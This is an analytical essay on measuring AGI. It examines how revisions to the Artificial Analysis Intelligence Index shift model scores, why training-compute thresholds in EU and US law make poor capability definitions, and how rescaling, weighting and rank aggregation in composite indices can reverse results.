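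Test designers can also remove the need for memory without meaning to make any claim about memory. AA-Briefcase, another test from the company, consists of business projects that last several simulated weeks. Artificial Analysis explains that models do each task in a separate run, without access to their earlier work. Some later tasks come with standard files that show what the earlier work should have produced. This sensibly stops one early mistake from ruining every later result, but it also lets a model with no long-term memory score highly on a project that would require a person to remember a great deal.

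### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

AA-Briefcase is tied for the largest component of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite that people often use to rank new models. The index is meant to compare models on realistic uses, and the company does not present any score on it as AGI. But it shows what could happen to an AGI threshold set on an average that someone keeps updating.

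Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, has four categories with 25% of the weight each:

| Category | Components and their weights in the whole index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, work across several business applications (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long professional documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software projects (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks that a model carries out by typing commands (10%) |
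| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks (15%); CritPt v2, physics problems (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, difficult academic questions (10%) |

The weights set how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the index, as much as a 15-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or a 30-point gain on GDP.pdf. Abilities the index doesn't test have a weight of zero. The index is mostly in English and text-based, and the company tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately. By contrast, the AGI Score gives at least a fifth of its points to vision and hearing.

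The index averages its components, but in some of them, success on one part of a task does little or nothing to make up for failure on another. In GDP.pdf, an answer must meet every criterion to earn any credit. In FrontierCode, a model that fails one essential check scores zero for that task. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, but a model that does something the task forbids gets none.

The difference can be large. When Artificial Analysis introduced AutomationBench-AA, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit but completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of tasks. A business that could easily finish a half-done job might care about the first figure, while one that wanted to leave the model unsupervised would care more about the second.

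Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, and it weights their components by how often people in each profession use the relevant abilities. Its finance and accounting index, for instance, gives 30% to carrying out multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. Frequency of use is a clear justification for these weights because each index has a specific purpose. There is no equally obvious list of tasks for general intelligence.

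### When the test changes but the model does not

Artificial Analysis has revised the index several times in 2026, and the same models have received very different scores.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 50 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 61 | 51 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 47 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |

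Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on 9 June. On 16 June, it released version 4.1 of its index, which had harder agentic tests and different weights, and the score fell to 60. By September it was 50. If a contract had defined AGI as a score of at least 60 on the latest version, Fable 5 would have been AGI in June but not in September.

A revision can also raise one model's score and lower another's. GPT-6 Astra gained four points between versions 4.3 and 5. GLM-5.3 fell from at least 42 points to 32 in the same revision, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The gap between the two models grew from at most 11 points to 25, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not convert old scores into new ones.

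Even small changes to an index can alter how the top models rank. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra under version 4.2 of its index. Later that month, the company replaced two components with a combined weight of 15%, and the two models tied at 53. Despite the tie, Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and scientific programming, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA.

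Scores can change even when the index keeps the same components and weights. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 points at release. In August, Artificial Analysis gave it 63 after upgrading the AI models that grade some of the answers and updating one of the tests.

Artificial Analysis has good reasons for these revisions. Some older tests had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. The Decoder reported that the highest score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3 in January. The company has also moved towards private questions, which developers can't train their models on. Tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of the index in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.

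Raschka (2026), who lists index scores in a gallery of model designs, deals with this by recording the version and date of each score. He warns that a difference between scores from different versions may come from the tests as well as the models. He also shows scores by category beside the total. Mistral Large 4, for example, scores 26 overall, but about 41 for knowledge work and 13 for science.

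With version 5, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. This could make a 2026 model easier to compare with one from 2024. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, though, someone would still have to decide which point on the scale marks AGI.

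## Do training compute and model counts measure capability?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as a single multiplication or addition. Once a model is finished, revising a test can't change this number. Several laws already use a level of training compute to decide which models they cover, so it may look like a ready-made AGI threshold.

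### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

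Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. For models that use only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count.

Many developers don't publish these figures. Epoch then estimates compute from the number of chips and the length of training or, if it doesn't know those, from the model's benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. When Epoch tested the score-based method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using score-based estimates as a proxy for capability is also circular, because they assume that a model with high scores used a lot of compute.

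### Why compute became a proxy

Developers have often made models more capable by training larger networks on more data, which takes more compute. Ho and colleagues measured how capability changed with compute within three families of Llama models. Models in the same family shared algorithms and data, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in capability. Each tenfold increase in compute raised capability by a similar amount, about 0.39 on average on their scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

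Compute is measured on a ratio scale, since 2 × 10^25 operations are twice as many as 10^25. But this doesn't mean capability is too. Doubling the compute would add only about 0.12 to a model's score, whether the score started at 1 or 2.

Compute also has a practical advantage over a test score because a developer can calculate it from the plan for a training run, before there is a model to test. A regulator can therefore tell a company in advance that it will have to meet certain duties.

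### What the legal thresholds do

The EU uses two compute thresholds, one in the AI Act and a lower one in the European Commission's guidelines on the Act. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land, 2025).

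Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for providers of models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

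These thresholds determine who has legal duties, and none of them defines AGI. If 10^26 FLOP were an AGI threshold, the first AGI would probably have been xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, the first model Epoch estimated to be above that level.

Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains that a model trained only to play chess or transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose under the EU rules, however much compute it used. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk for reasons other than compute, such as its number of registered users.

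### The same capability for less compute

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of this yearly reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the requirement falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

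The table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10 times | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

At the highest rate, a model trained two years from now could match today's model using less compute than even the EU's lower threshold. An AGI threshold in FLOP would therefore go out of date even if everyone agreed on it at first.

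The range is so wide partly because few models have both known compute and comparable scores. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, probably because OpenAI already had better methods than xAI. If the difference were instead due to one month's progress, a year at that rate would cut the compute required by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

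There may be no single conversion rate between old and new compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Ho reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The study attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The exact share is uncertain because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. But if the researchers are right, a company with a huge computing budget gains more from the same idea than a small laboratory does.

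### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but very likely used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, 0.56 below GPT-5. Based on the average relationship between compute and score in the Llama models, a gain of that size would have taken about 28 times as much compute with unchanged methods.

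Epoch attributes the result to a change in how OpenAI trained its models. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had typically used about 100 times as much compute as the training that followed. In late 2024, developers found ways to teach models to reason through problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. Epoch estimates that these methods could achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. For example, $20 million of pre-training followed by $2 million of the new training could match $200 million of pre-training followed by $2 million of the older training.

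SB 53 sensibly includes the compute for reinforcement learning in the total, but a total in FLOP still counts every operation equally, however much it improves the model. In Epoch's illustration, reinforcement learning makes up only a small part of the total yet replaces $180 million of pre-training.

Grok 4's large training run also did not produce an equally large lead. At about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it was still the largest known run in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find the model much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

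Compute still matters. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, because the company could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly without more total compute. But GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 show that we can't reliably rank models from different years or companies by compute alone.

### Compute that the total leaves out

Training compute does not include the computation a model uses to answer a question. Developers can increase that computation by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time and a program can check its answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 is correct is 88%. The model's training compute is the same whether it gets one attempt or 20.

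In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that using more computation per answer threatens laws based on training compute, since it could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. He also notes that a model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much computation per answer. A legal threshold could include the computation used for answers, but whether a model met it would then depend partly on how people use the model. The same model might qualify as AGI for a customer who pays for 20 attempts but not for one who pays for a single attempt.

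In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model's total usually also leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT but took only 3% as much compute to train. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from.

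We could add the teacher's compute to the student's. That would be a fairer measure of the compute used to create the ability, but an odd measure of the student's ability. If two students performed identically, the one whose teacher used more compute would appear more capable. Distillation is also mainly a way to catch up. It can reproduce an existing ability with less compute, but Ho notes that it doesn't give a developer at the frontier higher capabilities for the same compute.

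### A first filter or a poor measure?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to justify a fixed compute threshold in law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Distillation and longer reasoning are good evidence for her view, because they can let a dangerous model stay below the threshold.

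Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that high training compute gives a regulator reason to examine a model more closely, and that tests then show what the model can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they call these thresholds "one tool among many" and say it is a mistake to debate whether capability thresholds would be better, since regulators can use both. They also want more research on updating the thresholds and combining compute with other measures, such as a model's number of users.

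Some errors are acceptable in a filter but not in a definition. If a harmless model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, but a regulator that can also designate models for other reasons may still catch it. If AGI were defined by a FLOP threshold, no later test could correct a mistake, because any model above the threshold would be AGI by definition. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports using compute to decide which models to test, but not to decide which ones are AGI.

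Some researchers consider "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, a highly promising alternative. If a company's methods are five times as efficient as those of a reference year, 2 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 10^26. Effective compute should follow capability more closely than raw compute does, but estimating efficiency requires measuring how capable the resulting models are. This removes much of the advantage of knowing the number before testing. If efficiency depends on scale, the multiplier would also differ between large and small training runs.

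Regulators who keep a fixed threshold face demands both to lower it and to raise it, depending on whether the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability or only the leading models. *The Closing Window* argues that the threshold must fall as dangerous models become cheaper to train. But the EU defines systemic risk by whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* warns that 10^25 FLOP may soon no longer single those out. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

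### How many models are above the thresholds?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AI models will exceed training compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A higher count may look like a sign that AI is becoming more capable.

The researchers first projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They then estimated how much would go into training models for release, and divided that among large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In a typical case, models within a factor of ten of the largest one receive about 90% of the training compute. Repeating the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions gave a median and a 90% range for each year.

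| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the number of models in each year from 2020 to 2023, and every result fell within the 90% range. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they built the method using data from the same years.

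By mid-2025, Epoch had counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. That is compatible with the forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of the year, but it doesn't test the forecasts for 2026 and later. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch described the estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24. Its three scenarios for 2030 give 61, 235 and 528 models. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about how much companies will invest and how many will compete at the frontier.

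The count also depends on what we call a separate model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This avoids counting hundreds of minor variants, but it hides the difference between a model trained to reason and the one it came from. A count of all released models would depend even more on the rules for inclusion. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for a notable model, such as wide use or many citations.

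None of these counts shows what the best model can do. If 20 companies each trained a model as good as last year's best, the count would rise by 20 even though the best model available would be no more capable. It would rise by only one if a company trained a model that could do every job. The number of models is better evidence of how many developers can afford large training runs, or of how much work a regulator will have.

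Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect 14 to 16 new models to qualify each year, so a regulator's workload would stay fairly steady. But a relative threshold can't define AGI, because the largest model always qualifies, however limited it is. Seven models would have qualified in 2020.

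### How many copies can run at once?

People sometimes also count how many copies of a model can work at once. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI had enough computing power in late 2025 for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

The estimate of 7 million workers combines two approaches. The first starts from an estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's daily output would match that of roughly 80 million workers. The second approach accounts for the fact that GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On a set of software tasks, it used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, its daily output would match the work of only 2.4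 to 24 million people.

This count covers only tasks the model can already do. If GPT-5 can't do a task, 7 million copies of it often won't help. Many copies can achieve more than a single copy when they can divide up a project or check one another's attempts, but testers would have to measure that ability directly.

The number of copies can also grow much faster than the ability of each copy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A company could double the number of copies it runs by buying more chips, without changing the model. The number of copies would matter under a definition of AGI based on economic effect, since a million copies can do far more paid work than one. Under a definition based on cognitive parity or efficient learning, one copy would be enough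 to determine whether the system qualifies.

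## Can compute, model counts and benchmark scores be combined into one index?

A composite index could combine training compute, the number of models and benchmark scores, so that each might make up for the others' weaknesses. Organisations outside AI commonly use such indices, for example to rank countries on development or press freedom. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* is the standard guide to building one.

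The builder of an index has to take five steps:

1. Choose the components.
2. Rescale them, because nobody can add 10^26 operations to 70%.
3. Give each component a weight.
4. Combine the results, usually by averaging.
5. Choose the score that counts as AGI.

### An input, a count and a result

Training compute and benchmark scores are measured for a single model, but models are counted across a company, a country or a year. An index that combines all three can therefore only describe a situation, such as the state of AI in 2026. Even if the index passed the threshold, we wouldn't know which system was AGI.

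The index would also combine an input, compute, with an output, benchmark scores. Since more compute helps to raise scores, a larger training run would raise the index both directly and through better scores. It would also add one to the model count.

Averaging is useful when the components are separate measurements of the same thing. Averaging two thermometer readings gives a better estimate of a room's temperature than one reading does, but averaging a thermometer reading with a gas meter reading does not, because gas use also depends on how well the house holds heat. Similarly, the compute needed for a given ability depends on how efficient the training methods are.

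Compute might still add information to the index because it avoids two problems with benchmark scores. A developer can raise a score by training a model on the test questions, and a benchmark can't separate models once they all score close to 100%. The builder of the index would have to check that including compute does add information.

Double counting can also happen among benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined version 2 of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by six scores. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so averaging all six counted nearly the same information twice. By Sha and Zhao's measure, the six scores amounted to about two separate measurements.

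The economist Martin Ravallion, in *Mashup indices of development*, defines a mashup index as one for which existing theory and practice give "little or no guidance to its design", so its producer can set most of the parts freely. An index of compute, model counts and benchmark scores fits this description, since no theory of intelligence establishes how many models are equivalent to a percentage point on a test.

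### How rescaling can reverse the result

Suppose we want to compare two invented situations:

| | Largest training run | Models | Mean benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10^27 FLOP | 20 | 60% |
| Y | 10^26 FLOP | 100 | 70% |

We weight the three components equally, divide the number of models by 200 and set the AGI threshold at 0.6. If we also divide compute by 10^27, X gets (1 + 0.1 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.57 and Y gets (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.43. X scores higher, but neither reaches the threshold.

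We could instead put compute on a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase adds the same amount. If the scale runs from 0 at 10^24 FLOP to 1 at 10^27, then 10^26 is two-thirds of the way up. X still scores 0.57, but Y now scores (0.67 + 0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.62. Changing the compute scale alone has moved Y above both X and the threshold.

The logarithmic scale is easier to defend, because each tenfold increase in compute raised the capability of the Llama models by a similar amount. But someone still has to decide where the scale starts and how to treat the number of models. The AI Pluralism Index (2025) also puts counts on a logarithmic scale, capped at a reference value taken from its own data. With the same method and a reference value of 200, 20 models would score 0.57, compared with 0.10 on a linear scale.

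| Compute scale | Model count | X | Y | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10^27 | Divided by 200 | 0.57 | 0.43 | Neither |
| Logarithmic from 10^24 | Divided by 200 | 0.57 | 0.62 | Y |
| Logarithmic from 10^25 | Divided by 200 | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |
| Logarithmic from 10^24 | Divided by 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.49 | Neither |
| Logarithmic from 10^24 | Logarithmic, up to 200 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Both |

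Some index builders take the ends of the scale from the data instead of choosing them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the worst model on each benchmark a 0 and the best a 1. If the scores run from 60% to 80%, a model that scores 70% gets 0.5. Adding a model that scores 20% raises the 70% model's result to 0.83. This may be good enough for comparing one group of models, but the meaning of a fixed AGI threshold would change whenever the group changed.

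### How many models is a percentage point worth?

The weights in a combined index determine how much a change in one component counts relative to a change in another. With equal weights and model counts divided by 200, two more models raise the index as much as one percentage point on the benchmarks. If twenty companies each copied last year's best model, the index would rise as much as if the mean benchmark score had gone from 60% to 70%.

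The amount of extra compute needed to raise the compute score by one percentage point depends on the scale. If we divide compute by 10^27, it is 10^25 operations for a run of any size. On a logarithmic scale from 10^24 to 10^27, it is about 7% of the run's compute, which is far more operations for a large run than for a small one.

| Increase in the largest run | Worth when divided by 10^27 | Worth on the logarithmic scale |
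|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 0.9 percentage points, or 2 models | 33 percentage points, or 67 models |
| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 9 percentage points, or 18 models | 33 percentage points, or 67 models |
| 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | 90 percentage points, or 180 models | 33 percentage points, or 67 models |

These rates show how much double counting can distort the index. Suppose that in situation Y a company trains a new model with 10^27 FLOP, and the mean score rises from 70% to 76%. On the logarithmic scale, the index rises from 0.62 to 0.76. If the larger run had left the mean score at 70%, the index would still have reached 0.74. If the company had instead found a better method and reached 76% without using more compute, the index would have risen only to 0.64. Extra compute that didn't improve the score would therefore raise the index about five times as much as a better method that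 did.

Another problem is that nobody could set the index's cut-off at human level, because two of its three components, training compute in FLOP and number of models, have no value for a person. Only benchmarks can be given to people, which is how the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab could add human results to Ho and colleagues' scale in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*.

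### Why a weight can differ from actual influence

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) show in *Ratings and rankings* that a component's weight in an index often doesn't reflect its importance, although most readers assume it does. They measure a component's influence by how much of the variation in the final scores it can predict by itself.

In their example, a university dean judges staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If publication scores vary much more than the others, with seven times the variance, and the three are unrelated, publications predict 78% of the variation in the total. Teaching and administration predict 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6%, but its own formula gives 11%, and in this case the three shares have to add up to 100%.)

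The dean can fix this by rescaling all three scores to have the same spread. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, and neither is correlated with publications, each of them predicts 66% of the variation in the index, while publications predict only 23%. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count least in an index meant to treat all three equally.

Both problems would affect an AI index. If compute is divided by 10^27, every run below 10^25 FLOP scores less than 0.01, so compute would barely affect comparisons between early years but would strongly affect comparisons between recent ones. Compute and benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so they would reinforce each other, as teaching and administration did.

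The best-known real example is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme uses to compare countries by health, education and income. In 2009, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and income 33%, yet each of the four components predicted between 77% and 84% of the variation in countries' scores. Paruolo and colleagues called the weights "little more than cosmetic" because the components were so closely correlated.

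The average correlation between the components of the Human Development Index was 0.74, almost the same as the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between AI benchmarks. Reasonable people could therefore weight benchmarks differently and often get much the same overall ranking. Similar overall rankings are less reassuring for an AGI threshold, because it depends on the best models. When Sha and Zhao chose random weights for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different model came first 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

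Changing the weights does not always give each component its stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would do this in five indices and found them for only one, the Sustainable Society Index. Two of its components had the same weight, but one predicted about 65% of the variation in the index and the other about 10%. Equal influence would have required weights of 16% and 41%, respectively. The other four indices would have needed negative weights, so that doing better on some component lowered the overall score.

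### The Human Development Index changes its formula

In 2010 the HDI's developers changed several of its components and the limits used to rescale them. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the move from an arithmetic to a geometric mean affected the trade-offs between components most. The arithmetic mean treated health, schooling and income as perfect substitutes, and the developers wanted a low score in one to count for more.

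Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas:

old HDI = (health + schooling + income) ÷ 3

new HDI = (health × schooling × income)^(1/3)

Each component runs from 0 to 1. Under the old formula, a rise of 0.1 in the health component always added 0.033 to the HDI. Under the new one, the gain depends on the other two components. If longer life expectancy raises the health component from 0.5 to 0.6, the HDI rises by 0.019 in a poor country with 0.3 for schooling and 0.2 for income. It rises by 0.046, more than twice as much, in a rich country with 0.9 for both.

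Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, criticised the new formula for this reason. Its developers wanted to penalise imbalance, but the formula also greatly reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones, and he thought most users would not realise this. It valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

Other critics complained that the new formula made Africa look worse. Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that people should judge the method on whether it makes sense, whichever countries gain or lose. The rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), applied both formulas to the same data and found that the new one greatly lowered the scores of the least developed countries, many of them in sub-Saharan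 Africa.

Rodríguez's principle is a good defence against people choosing a formula that makes their favourite system pass as AGI. But comparing formulas on the same data, as his critics did, is the only way to find out how much a result depends on the formula. The builder of an AGI index should therefore settle on one formula first, then publish the results from the alternatives too.

A geometric mean would solve one of the problems in the example of X and Y, because dividing the number of models by 1,000 instead of 200 would lower both results in the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. The cut-off would still have to change, however, and the choice of scale for compute would matter as much as before. X leads by 0.39 to 0.33 when compute is divided by 10^27, but Y leads by 0.62 to 0.39 on the logarithmic scale from 10^24.

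No one has found a formula for the Human Development Index (HDI) that satisfies everybody. Ravallion proposed replacing it with an index from an existing family. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the indices in this family have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly.

### Do rankings avoid the problem?

We could avoid the problems with rescaling by using only the order of the numbers on each measure. X ranks first on compute, but Y ranks first on both model count and benchmark scores, so Y wins by majority vote.

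Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, explain what this means for AI benchmarks. If each component is a voter and there are at least three options to rank, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever the voters' rankings are.
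- If every voter places A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always gets its way.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on where they place any other option.

Majority voting can fail the first condition. Gordienko and colleagues ranked three language models on a test of formal logic by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Each model lost to another, so there was no winner. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark.

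Averaging the ranks always gives a consistent ranking but fails the last condition. Y's ranks are 2, 1 and 1, a total of 4, while X's are 1, 2 and 2, a total of 5, so Y is ahead because a lower total is better. Suppose we add two earlier years, both worse than X on every component and better than Y only on compute. Y drops to fourth on compute, which raises its total to 6, while X's stays at 5. X is now ahead of Y only because we added two years that nobody would call close to AGI.

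### Diversity and stability in benchmarks

Arrow's theorem leaves open how often such problems occur and how large they are. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured both in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. Their measure of diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order, and close to 1 if the tasks disagree as much as random rankings would.

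To measure stability, they looked for the changes that disturbed the ranking most among those that should not affect it. For benchmarks that combine rankings, they started with the top 20% of models and added weaker ones. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers to a task with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but leaves their expected order unchanged. Randomising half the answers halves the gaps, which has the same effect on the ranking as halving the task's weight.

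The more diverse a benchmark was, the more its ranking could change. Among benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with one measure of instability and 0.77 with another. The correlations were lower among those that combine rankings, at 0.61 and 0.50, perhaps partly because the researchers had to fill in missing results.

SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and no model could move by more than a third of the ranking. An early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and a model could move by 86% of the ranking. These shifts are worst cases, since the search could randomise almost all the answers to a task. When at least half the answers to every task stayed correct, a model on the leaderboard could still move by 45%.

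An index of compute, model counts and benchmark scores would be diverse because it is meant to combine different kinds of evidence. If the pattern Zhang and Hardt describe holds for such an index, its results would depend heavily on choices that have nothing to do with AI.

Gordienko and colleagues reply that Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings could occur, while real benchmarks have more structure. They prove that majority voting meets the other conditions when the rankings follow certain patterns. One such pattern is that we can line up the models so that each measure has a single favourite and likes models less the further they are from it. They then tested how often majority voting gave a consistent ranking when they combined three measures:

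| Measures combined | Consistent rankings |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 100% |
| Two of accuracy and one of efficiency | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy and two of efficiency | 80.8% |

This reply is fair, since even the last figure is high. But consistency was easiest to achieve when the measures were nearly the same, which is when there is least reason to combine them. The last row is closest to an index that combines an input, a count and a result. Even a perfectly consistent ranking has no natural cut-off, because some situation always ranks first, however limited its AI is.

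### What would justify an index

The builder of an index needs some way to show that one set of choices is better than another. For its own index of fiscal advocacy, the OECD started from "a theoretical framework representing an agreed concept", and chose the components and weights with a group of experts. Since people do not agree on a concept of AGI, an index would have to state which one it uses. It would then need three further things:

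- **Weights fitted to an outcome people care about.** For a definition based on paid work, this could be the share of randomly chosen paid tasks that AI completes to the customer's satisfaction. The builder would look for the weights that best predict this share.
- **A test on new data.** Weights fitted to results up to 2025 should predict the results for 2026. If the index predicts them no better than benchmark scores alone, compute and model counts have not earned their place.
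- **A report on how much each choice matters.** The builder should recalculate the index with other scales, weights and formulas, and show how often the verdict changes.

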